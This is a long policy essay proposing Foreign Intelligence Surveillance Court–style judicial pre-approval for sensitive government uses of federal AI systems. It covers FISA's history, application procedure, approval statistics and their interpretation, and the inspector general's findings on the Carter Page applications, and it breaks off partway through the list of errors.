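# Requiring a judge's approval before the government uses a federal AI system: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as a model

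## How the surveillance court works and why it is proposed as a model for government AI

Judicial pre-approval means that an official may not act until a judge has reviewed and granted a written request. American police need this approval to search a house. Since 1978, federal agents have needed similar approval to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. They apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose 11 federal district judges rule, mostly in secret, on requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). People who want to require similar approval for certain government uses of artificial intelligence can study the court's nearly fifty-year record.

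An agency might want to know who is organising a large protest. One of its analysts could ask a federal AI system to search travel records, location data from a commercial broker, social media posts and old case files together, and to write a profile of each organiser's associates, finances and movements. A federal AI system is an advanced general-purpose AI model that the US government owns, runs or uses under contract. The search involves no phone tap or entry into a home. *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026), by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, gives a similar hypothetical example. In it, an FBI agent opens an assessment, a type of inquiry that needs no suspected crime, and prompts an AI model to summarise everything public about a person and to find posts related to "Antifa ideologies". A law on the subject would treat such a request as a "sensitive use", meaning a domestic use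 of a federal AI system that needs approval in advance.

No general US law requires a judge's approval for government use of AI, though older rules still govern particular steps. Agents who want to listen to an organiser's calls need a court order, whether a person or a model does the listening. But if the agency already holds the data, or can buy it or read it on the open web, often no judge is involved. Just Security, in *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702*, quotes a declaration warning that AI could merge millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population live, which existing federal law does not address.

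Members of Congress introduced bills in 2026 to close parts of this gap. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant before the government buys Americans' data from brokers, according to the Office of Rep. Lofgren. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on Pentagon AI seeks to limit AI-powered mass surveillance at home, according to *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026). Neither bill is law. Meanwhile, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, replacing a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards.

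### Why a judge, and why beforehand

A warrant is a judge's written permission for officials to carry out a particular search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause, which means enough specific facts for a reasonable person to believe that the case meets the legal condition for the search. To search a burglary suspect's garage, police must show that the stolen goods are probably inside, while to wiretap a person under FISA, the government must show that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Probable cause is therefore a standard for how strong the evidence must be, and lawmakers still have to decide what the evidence must show.

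The officer who gathers the facts does not decide whether they suffice. In *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries*, Alex Joel (2026), formerly the civil liberties officer for the Director of National Intelligence, takes the classic reason from *Johnson v. United States*, a Supreme Court case of the 1940s. The justices wanted a "neutral and detached magistrate" to draw the inferences because the officer is competing to catch criminals. Even an investigator acting in good faith will find it hard to notice that the evidence is thin after spending months on a suspect.

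Federal judges are also hard to punish for saying no. They hold office for life, the president cannot dismiss them, and Congress can remove them only if the House impeaches and the Senate convicts. Many of the other possible overseers of government AI, such as inspectors general, privacy officers and review boards, sit inside the executive branch. How firmly they can resist a president depends on how well the law protects them from dismissal, and a president who dislikes their findings may try to replace them. Judges would remain independent even if executive officials lost every legal protection. But a judge mostly knows what the agency chooses to present, and can do nothing about an official who never applies for approval.

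The case for requiring approval in advance is stronger for AI than it was for wiretaps, if O'Keefe's argument in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) is right. Soldiers and civil servants have always been a check on the executive branch they serve, because they have views of their own, must obey the law, and can go to prison if they break it. An agency could replace them with AI systems built to obey, and one such system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. O'Keefe imagines a system that merges purchased data, web pages, intelligence, camera footage and mortgage applications to find crimes. A malicious government could use it against opponents and ignore allies, and the people it prosecuted would have great difficulty proving that they had been singled out. O'Keefe would have Congress approve such deployments rather than a judge, but the reason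 for requiring approval in advance is the same.

Joel comes closer to proposing the FISC itself, though for a narrower task. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and it also collects the messages of Americans who correspond with them. A query is a search of these collected communications. Joel would require the FISC to approve "sensitive" queries, such as those about politicians and journalists, before agents see the results, and would extend the category to people taking part in protected activity such as protest. The court did something similar for a transitional period, when it reviewed searches of telephone records the government already held, using a standard lower than probable cause. This precedent partly answers the doubt about whether judges can supervise analysis as well as collection, which matters because the agency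 in the protest example collects nothing new.

### From the Keith case to the 1978 Act

The legal reasoning behind FISA goes back to *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), which lawyers call the Keith case after the district judge, Damon Keith. Federal prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with dynamiting a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Before trial, the defendants asked whether the government had been listening to them. Attorney General John Mitchell replied in an affidavit that agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps that Mitchell had approved, without a judge, to protect the nation from domestic organisations seeking to "attack and subvert the existing structure of the Government". Keith held the surveillance unlawful, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. No justice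 dissented, though one took no part.

The government had made practical arguments, and officials still make versions of them. It argued that intelligence work goes on continuously and differs from collecting evidence for a trial, that judges lack the knowledge to weigh the "complex and subtle factors" in security decisions, and that clerks and stenographers might leak information. Instead of a warrant, it proposed a limited review afterwards, in which a court would intervene only if the Attorney General had acted arbitrarily.

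Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, conceded that the position had some practical force but rejected it. He reasoned that people whose duty is to investigate and prosecute should not be the only judges of when to use intrusive methods. He also thought political cases more dangerous than ordinary crime, because governments tend to suspect those who dispute their policies most fervently and because "domestic security" is such a vague purpose. Review afterwards, he added, would never reach the wiretaps that led to no prosecution. The same problem applies to the protest profiles, because most would lead to no trial and the organisers would probably never learn of them, so no court would have occasion to review them.

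The Keith decision is a limited precedent for AI because it concerned wiretaps and did not consider what officials may do with records they already have. Powell also confined it to domestic groups with no significant foreign connection and left open what the president may do about foreign powers. Congress took up that question six years later. By then the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, had found that the government had collected and misused huge amounts of information about Americans' political beliefs and associations. According to Joel, the Keith decision and the committee's findings featured prominently when Congress wrote FISA.

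FISA covers foreign powers and their agents, so a purely domestic protest group falls outside the FISC's ordinary work. Investigators who want to wiretap such a group must go to an ordinary court under the criminal wiretap law of 1968. The FISC can serve as a model for an AI statute, but Congress would have to expand the court's jurisdiction before it could rule on the protest case.

### One request, step by step

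Suppose the FBI suspects that an American engineer is passing secrets to a foreign intelligence service and wants to read the engineer's email as it arrives. The engineer is a U.S. person, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, U.S. corporations, and associations made up largely of citizens and permanent residents.

An FBI agent first drafts the facts and, under internal rules called the Woods procedures, must keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement. Justice Department lawyers then prepare the application. By federal statute, it must identify or describe the target, explain under oath why the FBI believes that the engineer works for a foreign power and that the email account is in use, and list any earlier applications about the same person or account. It must also summarise the investigative methods the FBI has already tried and, since a 2024 amendment, include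 any facts the applicant knows that might clear the engineer.

The Attorney General must approve the application. A senior official, such as the national security adviser or the director of the FBI, must certify that the information is foreign intelligence, that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it, and that getting it is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. Getting it had to be "the purpose" until October 2001, when Congress loosened the wording after the September 11 attacks.

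The government sends the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a draft, called the proposed application, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. According to the court's description of its procedure, a staff lawyer then reads the draft, often questions the government about it, and writes an analysis for the judge. This analysis has been required for applications against U.S. persons since 2024. Under the U.S. Code, the lawyer must assess the evidence for probable cause, point out material weaknesses and recommend that the judge approve, deny or change the request.

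The analysis goes to the one judge on duty in Washington that week. The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's 11 members from sitting district judges in at least seven judicial circuits. Each serves up to seven years and cannot be reappointed, so none has a reason to please whoever makes the appointments. The staff do not tell the government which judge will be on duty until the close of business on the Friday before, after the deadline for that week's drafts, so that government lawyers cannot time a request for a friendly judge.

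The proceeding is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only from the government. Ordinary search warrants work the same way, because a suspect who learns of a wiretap will stop talking. The FISC also has to protect classified material. The duty judge can say they intend to approve the application, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, add conditions or refuse. If there is a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends with a witness from the agency. If the judge raises concerns, the government usually revises its request to meet them and sometimes withdraws it, which makes the court's approval counts difficult to interpret.

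Before signing the order, the judge must find, under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section, probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, the email account. Congress defined "agent" narrowly for Americans. In Joel's summary, the person must, for example, knowingly take part in clandestine intelligence work, sabotage or international terrorism for a foreign power. The judge has much less room to question the senior official's certification of why the government wants the information, and may reject it only if it is "clearly erroneous".

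To protect free expression, Congress barred judges from treating a U.S. person as a foreign agent "solely" because of conduct that the First Amendment protects, such as speech, worship, journalism and peaceful assembly. The word "solely" means that an application may still rely on a person's speeches together with other facts. The clause therefore gives less protection to someone who organises protests and also meets foreign officials than to someone who only organises protests.

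The signed order specifies the target, the account, the type of information, the method and the period. The judge also issues a secondary order that requires a company, here the email provider, to help and to keep the matter secret, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. Judges must write down their reasons for refusing an application but generally do not when they grant one. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, said that judges do not write opinions to explain an ordinary finding of probable cause, so there is little to publish (MLex, 2026).

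A judge can approve surveillance of a U.S. person for up to 90 days and of a foreign target for up to a year. To continue surveillance of the engineer, the FBI must apply again and report what the surveillance has produced, or explain why it has produced nothing. Because the judges rotate, several may see a long-running case. Congress decided in 2024 that the original judge should rule on extensions for U.S. persons where practicable, presumably because that judge is best able to notice when the government's account has changed.

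A wiretap also picks up people whom nobody suspects. The Supreme Court noted in the Keith case that the average criminal wiretap in 1970 involved 44 people and 655 conversations, fewer than half of them incriminating. FISA addresses this through minimization, meaning rules that limit how the government collects, keeps and shares information about Americans. The judge must find that the proposed rules meet the statutory definition before signing the order. The statute allows the judge to check later whether agents followed the rules, but does not require it.

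Applying to the court is slow. One released application, to surveil the former Trump campaign adviser Carter Page, runs to more than 80 pages. Matt Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, told Congress in 2023 that getting an order could take weeks, and that officials searching existing data early in an investigation often know too little to show probable cause. Olsen was opposing a warrant requirement for those searches, but an agency could make the same objection to almost any rule requiring approval to use AI, where a request may take seconds to type.

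The engineer's order is an example of use approval, which covers one specified action against one specified target. For foreigners abroad, Congress has already accepted a less demanding arrangement in Section 702, under which the court gives program approval to general rules for many future actions. The judges review the procedures every year but, as Just Security notes in *AI Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, play no role in deciding whom the National Security Agency targets. Joel cites an official count of 349,823 targets in 2025. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but agencies continue under approvals that run until March 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes an attempt to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Lawmakers could put federal AI systems under either arrangement. A judge might rule on the protest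 profiles themselves, or might give yearly approval to the rules analysts follow when writing profiles, without ever seeing the organisers' names.

### Emergencies, appeals and outside lawyers

If the engineer is about to fly abroad with a laptop, the FBI cannot wait a week for an order. The Attorney General may then authorise surveillance at once, after reasonably determining that there is an emergency and that the facts would support an order. The Attorney General must tell a FISC judge at the time and file a full application within seven days. The criminal wiretap law that the Supreme Court examined in the Keith case gave officials 48 hours to apply.

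If the judge refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance must stop. The government may not use the results in any trial or official proceeding. Officials may not otherwise use or disclose what they learned about a U.S. person without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious harm. These rules are strict on paper, but Congress made the Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, responsible for checking compliance. Seven days would also let the government learn far more with AI than with a wiretap, which yields only a week of calls. An AI system might profile everyone who attended the protest in that time, and analysts would still know what they had read if the judge later refused.

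Appeals come mostly from the government. If a FISC judge refuses an application, the government may not submit the same application to another FISC judge. It may appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, whose three judges are also picked by the Chief Justice, and then to the Supreme Court. The target cannot appeal an approval because the target does not know about it.

Companies sometimes oppose the government before the surveillance court. Yahoo refused to obey government directives in 2007 and lost the following year, first in the surveillance court and then in the Court of Review. In 2022 another company, whose name is still secret, challenged a Section 702 directive and won, and the Court of Review upheld the result in 2023. Both cases arose because the government needed a company's help to get the data. An agency that runs AI on its own databases does not need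 an email provider's help. The company that supplied the model might object to how the government uses it, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, but it may never learn of a particular request.

The court can also appoint an amicus (short for *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"), a security-cleared outside lawyer or expert who gives arguments the government might not make. Under the present system, which Congress created in 2015, the court must appoint an amicus when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. It may appoint one, including a technical expert, in any other case. A 2024 amendment added a presumption in favour of an amicus in the yearly Section 702 review. It also limited amici to the issues the court identifies, which EPIC regards as a serious mistake, since an outside expert can spot issues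 the judge has missed.

By EPIC's count, the FISC appointed amici only 29 times between 2015 and the end of 2023, and the FISA courts never appointed one in a case about an individual surveillance application. The FISC explains that most applications involve settled law and familiar technology, and that an amicus causes delay. That is reasonable for a routine application, such as one for an engineer's email. The first requests to use a federal AI system would involve unsettled law and unfamiliar technology, so there would be good reason to appoint an amicus in those cases. After a hundred similar requests, however, the court may treat one against a protest organiser as routine and decide it doesn't need an amicus.

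### Five questions for each case

Systems of advance approval differ mainly in how their designers answered five questions. The same questions apply to each episode in the FISC's history and to any AI law modeled on the court. The protest profiles show why none of these questions has an obvious answer.

1. Who must ask? Under FISA it is a federal officer with the Attorney General's approval. If an AI law bound only the FBI, another department could write the profiles, or a contractor could write them and sell the department the result.

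2. What triggers the duty? For a wiretap it is the act of collecting. The analyst in the example collects nothing, so the law would have to attach to the analysis, for instance to any search across several databases about a named American.

3. What does the judge see? A FISC judge sees sworn facts from one side and a staff lawyer's critique. To judge the profiles, a court would probably also need to know which databases the system searches, what the analyst asked it to do and how it decides who counts as an organiser.

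4. What standard applies? Organising a protest is lawful and the organisers work for no foreign power, so probable cause of the FISA kind would rule the request out. A looser test, such as a reasonable likelihood of finding useful information, might let nearly every request in.

5. What happens after approval? A FISA order expires and comes with minimization rules. Somebody would have to decide how long the agency may keep the profiles, whether the analyst may put further questions to the system without going back to the judge, and who reads the logs to find out.

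## What the court's approval rates show

In 2012 the government submitted 1,789 applications to the FISC for electronic surveillance, such as phone taps or email interception. It withdrew one, and the judges denied none. Critics who call the court a "rubber stamp" are usually referring to figures like these. If they are right, a similar court for federal AI would add paperwork for agencies but do little to protect the people named in their requests.

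The earlier record is just as one-sided. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* lists yearly figures from official reports, with about 15,000 applications and no denials from 1979 to 2002. The court came closest to a denial in 1997, when a judge accepted that the target was probably a foreign agent but declined to approve the application as written. In 2002 the court approved two applications only with changes. The government appealed, treating the changes as partial denials, and the Court of Review told the FISC to grant both as submitted.

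The first four recorded denials came in 2003, and the government later obtained approval in two of those cases. According to an older edition of the list, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, the government answered one denial with amended orders, which the judge approved later the same day. In the other case, the court partly reconsidered its denial, and in 2004 it approved a revised application for the same target. By the end of 2015, the government had presented about 38,000 applications, and the court had denied 17 in whole or in part, or roughly one in 2,200.

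The published figures change abruptly after 2015, mainly because a second office began counting. The Justice Department counts final applications, the signed requests on which a judge formally rules. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts the outcomes of drafts. The table uses EPIC's list for the years up to 2017 and the two offices' own reports after that.

| Year | Who counted | Applications | Modified | Denied in whole or part | Share modified or denied |
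|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Justice Department | 199 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2003 | Justice Department | 1,727 | 79 | 4 | 5% |
| 2007 | Justice Department | 2,371 | 86 | 4 | 4% |
| 2012 | Justice Department | 1,789 | 40 | 0 | 2% |
| 2017 | Courts' office | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2024 | Courts' office | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | Courts' office | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |
| 2025 | Justice Department | 250 | 8 | 0 | 3% |

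The rows for 1979 and 2012 and the last row cover applications for electronic surveillance. The other rows also include applications only to search property.

### Why the two offices disagree

Most of the bargaining over an application takes place in the week between the draft and the final version. In two letters to Congress, Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, wrote that the approval rate of over 99 percent quoted in newspapers came from reports that cover only final applications (Walton 2013). The government changes many applications before that stage and never files some of them, often because a judge has indicated that they would be denied.

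The court then began to keep its own tally. Walton reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters before it from July to September 2013. These were changes to the information the government supplied or the powers it received, and they excluded corrections of typing errors. The official report for all of 2013 showed only 34 modified applications out of 1,588, or about 2 percent. The two figures cover slightly different sets of cases, but the gap is so wide that the official count must have omitted most of the judges' interventions.

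Readers disagreed about what the new number meant. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, concluded that the court "bounces a quarter of the government's applications". That overstates the court's resistance, because the tally includes cases in which the government added some facts and then received everything it had asked for. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that the data was "practically useless" without a better sense of what kind of resistance the judges offered. Walton had conceded part of this point. The exchanges are mostly informal, and whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it can be matters of judgement.

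Congress required a fuller public count in 2015. The courts' office now records a denial if the government abandons a draft after learning that the judge will not grant it, and a partial denial if the judge approves only some of the targets, places or methods. A modification is any substantive change to the government's proposed order, such as a shorter duration, a new duty to report back or stricter minimization rules.

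The courts and the Justice Department count applications differently, and their results for 2017 diverged. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,614 applications of all kinds, including requests for business records. The judges granted 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. The Washington Times (2018) called this a record, compared with 21 rejections in all previous years. But emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national security blog, objected that the courts' method was only two and a half years old, so its results could not be compared with earlier decades. By the Justice Department's method, 2017 was an ordinary year, with 1,349 final applications, two withdrawals and no denials. FPRI's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018) cautioned that the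 raw numbers offer little insight by themselves.

In three of the 2017 matters, the court had told the government that it was considering appointing an outside lawyer, or amicus, to address a legal question in the draft. The government then dropped the request or changed it enough to remove the question. One was counted in the statistics as a modification, one as a partial denial and one as a full denial. The prospect of an amicus may have influenced the government as much as the judge's own doubts did. Dropping a request does not always end the matter, because, as emptywheel points out, the government sometimes takes its wiretapping elsewhere when the FISC rejects a practice.

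### The 2025 figures

A Department of Justice letter to Congress (2026) gives two counts of applications for 2025. The courts' office counted 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The Justice Department counted 254 final applications, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250, with changes to eight.

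The counts are compatible. The judges denied three requests in full, which matches the difference between 257 and 254, so the government probably never filed final versions of those requests. Most of the 82 modifications don't appear in the department's figures because the government had already written the judge's changes into the final application. The partial denials are harder to trace because the department says that the court "approved collection activity" in all 250 cases, which would be true even if a judge had removed one of the targets from an application.

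Some accounts put the 2025 total at 216, probably because they mistook one line of the courts' table for the total. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts lists 40 requests for electronic surveillance only, 14 for physical searches only and 254 for both. Counting only the largest line would miss 54 requests. If 216 is the equivalent line for 2025, the other 41 requests were for one kind of authority alone. That fits the Justice Department's count of four final applications for a physical search only, which would leave about 37 requests for electronic surveillance only, close to the 40 in 2024.

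By the courts' count, the judges changed or refused 100 of 257 requests in 2025, or 39 percent. From 2016 to 2024, the share never rose above about a third. The judges may have become stricter, perhaps with help from the staff analysis that became compulsory in 2024, or the applications may have become worse, but the published figures don't show which.

Even this fuller count omits some of the court's work. If a judge asks for more evidence and the government adds it to the application, the courts' office records no modification unless the proposed order changes too. The count also includes minor modifications. An order that allows everything the government wanted but requires a report after 30 days counts the same as one that halves the period of surveillance.

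The judges also have far fewer applications to read than they once did. The total fell from 2,371 in 2007 to 257 in 2025, or from about 46 a week to five. If a law sent requests to use AI to the same court, the total could quickly rise again, and judges with less time for each request would probably ask fewer questions.

Refusals count equally in the statistics, whatever their importance. In January 2025 the court refused to let the government use a particular surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet the requirements of FISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2025), published a redacted version of the opinion that July. Such a ruling can affect every later case in which an agency wants to use the same technique, but it counts the same in the yearly total as a refusal made because the government failed to show that a suspect uses a certain phone.

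A month later the court refused to approve a program. Under Section 702 the government submits a certification, in which it asks the court to approve the collection of one broad category of foreign intelligence and the rules for collecting it. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), and the government sought a certification for that purpose. The court denied it on 20 February 2025 and approved a revised one seven weeks later, on 9 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. The denial is not among the 18 in the table, which leaves out Section 702, although a certification can cover far more people than any single application.

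The totals also exclude requests that don't need a judge's approval. For example, the FBI can use a national security letter to order a bank, phone company or internet provider to hand over customer records. The Department of Justice reports about 29,000 such requests in 2025, more than 100 for every application that reached the court. The records are less revealing than the contents of calls, but an agency that can get what it needs by letter has no reason to apply to a judge who might refuse.

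### Ordinary wiretaps

Other American judges refuse wiretaps about as rarely as the FISC does. Walton noted that from 2008 to 2012 judges declined to authorise five of 13,593 criminal wiretap requests, or about one in 2,700. For the same five years, EPIC lists three full or partial FISC denials among roughly 8,400 applications, or one in 2,800. Walton argued that the FISC had the lower approval rate, presumably because the government withdrew some of its FISC applications, including eight in 2009.

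The similarity in approval rates is evidence against the idea that secrecy, or the way the Chief Justice picks the judges, makes the FISC unusually lenient. High rates everywhere have two obvious explanations. Government lawyers may file only the requests they expect to win, since a refusal wastes weeks of work. Or judges who hear from only one side may approve too much, whichever court they sit in. Either could also raise approval rates at a new court for AI requests.

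Criminal wiretaps and FISA orders differ greatly after approval, though. A criminal wiretap lasts up to 30 days before the judge must consider an extension, compared with 90 days for a FISA order against a U.S. person. Criminal wiretaps also tend to lead to arrests. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorised 1,735 criminal wiretaps that year, and by the end of December police had arrested 5,633 people as a result of wiretaps. Defendants who go to trial can challenge the wiretap, which gives their lawyers a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the application.

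FISA surveillance seldom reaches that point. In 2025, ODNI reports, the government gave notice in just six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information, while FISA electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people. So an error in a FISA application, or in a request to profile protest organisers, is very unlikely to come to light in court, whereas an error in a criminal application might. The same high approval rate is therefore more worrying in a secret court than in an ordinary one.

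### The same rate from a strict judge and a lax one

Judges who have served on the FISC reject the charge that it is a rubber stamp. Boasberg, the former presiding judge, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that about 20 percent of applications have to change before the court approves them. That is close to the courts' own count, in which judges modified 21 to 26 percent of applications each year from 2016 to 2021. MLex quotes Boasberg as saying that judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target will use a particular computer, and not the target's wife, and how it knows that a contact was not innocent.

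The judges changed a fifth of the applications they saw, so they were not approving everything automatically. But the changes show only that the judges made an effort, and the critics' real complaint is about accuracy. A judge can question a weak passage in an application, but if the FBI has left out a fact that undermines its case, there may be no weak passage to question. Investigators later found serious errors in applications that the court had approved.

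A simple calculation shows why the approval rate cannot settle the argument. Suppose that agencies send a judge 1,000 requests to use a federal AI system, and call a request unfit if it would fail the legal test once the judge knew everything in the agency's files. Assume also that the judge never refuses a fit request. Then:

denial rate = share of requests that are unfit × share of unfit requests that the judge catches

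Of 1,000 requests from careful agencies, 20 might be unfit. A strict judge might catch 90 percent of those, denying 18 and approving two. Of 1,000 requests from careless agencies, 180 might be unfit. A lax judge might catch only 10 percent of those, denying 18 and approving 162. Both judges deny 1.8 percent of all requests and approve the other 982, but about one in 500 of the strict judge's approvals is a mistake, compared with about one in six of the lax judge's.

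The actual figures are just as inconclusive. In 2025 the FISC denied 7 percent of proposed applications in whole or in part. If the judges caught nine in ten of the unfit requests, about 8 percent of all requests were unfit. If they caught one in ten, the share was 70 percent. The denial rate alone can't rule out the second figure, which is hard to believe only because of what else people know about the Justice Department. Judges also sometimes refuse requests they should have granted, which adds another unknown.

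The quality of the requests also depends on the judge. Lawyers who expect hard questions prepare better applications and drop the hopeless ones, so a strict court may deny few requests. A lenient court may also deny few, because lawyers who expect no questions may grow careless and the judge may miss their errors. Either strictness or leniency could explain why the court denied no requests before 2003. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to judge a new AI court by whether it refused a certain share of requests. The judges could meet such a target by refusing good requests, and the agencies could help by submitting bad ones.

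### Data that would settle the question

The most direct method is to audit a random sample of approved requests against the agency's own files. The sample need not be large. If auditors checked 30 approvals by the lax judge in the example, they would find five mistakes on average and have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If they checked 30 by the strict judge, they would have about a 6 percent chance of finding any. The auditors would need full access to the files and enough independence to report what they found.

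A court could also test its judges with planted requests, each containing a known flaw, such as a source whose unreliability the agency has concealed. Given 20 of these, the strict judge would catch about 18 and the lax judge about two. The test would measure the catch rate directly, which a count of denials cannot do. Real judges might resent it, and someone would have to make sure that no agency acted on an order approving a fictional request, but knowing the judges' error rate would be worth some inconvenience.

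Another option is to give the same batch of requests to two judges who do not confer, and count the denials they share. Two strict judges would each deny 18 of the 20 unfit requests and would agree on about 16. Two lax judges would each deny 18 of the 180 unfit requests, but if they caught them roughly at random, they would agree on only about two. Multiplying the two judges' denials and dividing by the number they share estimates the total number of unfit requests. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is about 20 for the strict judges (18 × 18 ÷ 16) and about 160 for the lax ones (18 × 18 ÷ 2).

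Better records of the court's interventions would also help, and would answer Vladeck's objection. For each request, the court could record what the government first asked for, what the judge questioned, what changed, and whether the change narrowed the surveillance or only improved the paperwork. It could publish yearly totals for each kind of change without revealing any target. Readers could then tell whether judges protected many people from unjustified surveillance that year or mostly asked for extra reports.

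Of these methods, only the audit and the planted requests would reveal whether judges are approving requests that misstate or omit facts. Two judges who read the same misleading application will probably both approve it, and a full record of their questions will show only that they didn't ask about the missing fact. Someone has to check the FBI's own files to find out what it left out of an application.

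## The Carter Page applications and the Inspector General's findings

The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the department's and the FBI's records, reviewed four applications to wiretap Carter Page, who advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. Four judges had approved the applications, and prosecutors never charged Page with a crime. Investigators examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. The inspector general's *Review of Four FISA Applications*, published on 9 December 2019, lists 17 significant errors and omissions in what the FBI had given the surveillance court.

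### Four orders in eleven months

The FBI opened its investigation, called Crossfire Hurricane, on 31 July 2016. A friendly government had reported that George Papadopoulos, another of Trump's foreign policy advisers, had suggested in a conversation that Russia might help the campaign by anonymously releasing information damaging to Hillary Clinton. In August the agents discussed wiretapping Page but did not pursue it because government lawyers thought the evidence too weak.

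On 19 September the agents received six reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Fusion GPS, a Washington research firm whose client had ties to the Democratic Party, was paying Steele to look for links between Trump and Russia. The agents went back to the FBI's lawyers the same day. The inspector general concluded that Steele's reports played a "central and essential role" in the decision to apply.

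| Application | Date of order | Judge | Official who approved it for the Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 October 2016 | Rosemary Collyer | Sally Yates |
| First renewal | 12 January 2017 | Michael Mosman | Sally Yates |
| Second renewal | 7 April 2017 | Anne Conway | Dana Boente |
| Third renewal | 29 June 2017 | Raymond Dearie | Rod Rosenstein |

Each judge signed the orders exactly as the government had proposed them and held no hearing. The last order expired on 22 September 2017.

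The government had to show probable cause to believe that Russia was a foreign power, which nobody doubted, and that Page was its agent. The judges cited the clause of FISA that covers people who knowingly help or conspire with others in activities such as secret intelligence work for a foreign power. Meeting Russian officials or sharing their views would not have been enough.

The FBI's case had five parts. The FBI described Russia's efforts to influence the election, the report about Papadopoulos, and Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It also quoted Page telling an FBI informant that "the Russians" would give him an "open checkbook" for a think tank. The fifth part alleged that Page was coordinating with Russia on the election, and for this the FBI relied entirely on Steele. Steele reported that Page had secretly met Igor Sechin, the head of the oil company Rosneft,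 and Igor Divyekin, a senior Russian official, in Moscow in July 2016. He also reported that Page was a go-between for the campaign's manager, Paul Manafort, in a "well-developed conspiracy" with the Kremlin.

The Justice Department scrutinized the first application more than usual. Stuart Evans, a senior lawyer there, repeatedly asked whether Steele was working for Trump's opponents. As a result, the department told Judge Collyer in a footnote that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign.

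The court's staff lawyer read the proposed application and raised four points. One was how Steele came to have a network of sources, and another was an unclear sentence about his other reporting. The remaining two concerned the accounts or devices that Page was thought to use. In response, the department corrected a mistake about an email account, and the FBI dropped one item from the request because its supporting information was out of date. Walton had described this sort of informal bargaining to Congress in 2013. It improved the application, but none of the four points concerned the facts that the FBI had left out.

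### The seventeen errors

FBI policy required every factual statement in an application to be "scrupulously accurate", and the court's rules required the government to include all material facts. The first application fell short in seven significant ways:

1. It omitted Page's earlier relationship with another US agency.
2. It overstated how far the FBI had confirmed Steele's past reporting.
3. It omitted Steele's own description of an important source as a "boaster" who might embellish, and the fact that the FBI had just opened an investigation of that source.
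4. It stated that Steele had probably not given information directly to Yahoo News, on the mistaken premise that Steele had shared it only with the FBI and Fusion GPS.
5. It omitted Papadopoulos's recorded denial that the campaign was working with Russia.
6. It omitted Page's recorded statement that he had never met Manafort.
7. It quoted incriminating remarks by Page from another recorded conversation but left out his denials.

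The FBI repeated all seven in the renewals. The inspector general found ten more in one or more of those later applications:

8. Steele's main source had contradicted parts of Steele's reports.
9. The other agency had reminded the FBI about its relationship with Page, and the FBI again left it out.
10. People who had worked with Steele had questioned his judgement.
11. Bruce Ohr, a Justice Department official, had told the FBI that Steele was "desperate" for Trump to lose.
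12. The FBI had learned more about the Democratic Party's connection to Steele's work but did not update its description.
13. Steele had admitted in a foreign court case to briefing journalists, yet the statement about Yahoo News stayed in.
14. An FBI review had found Steele's past reporting on crime only "minimally corroborated".
15. Papadopoulos had made a second recorded denial.
16. Joseph Mifsud, the man suspected of passing Russia's offer to Papadopoulos, had denied doing so.
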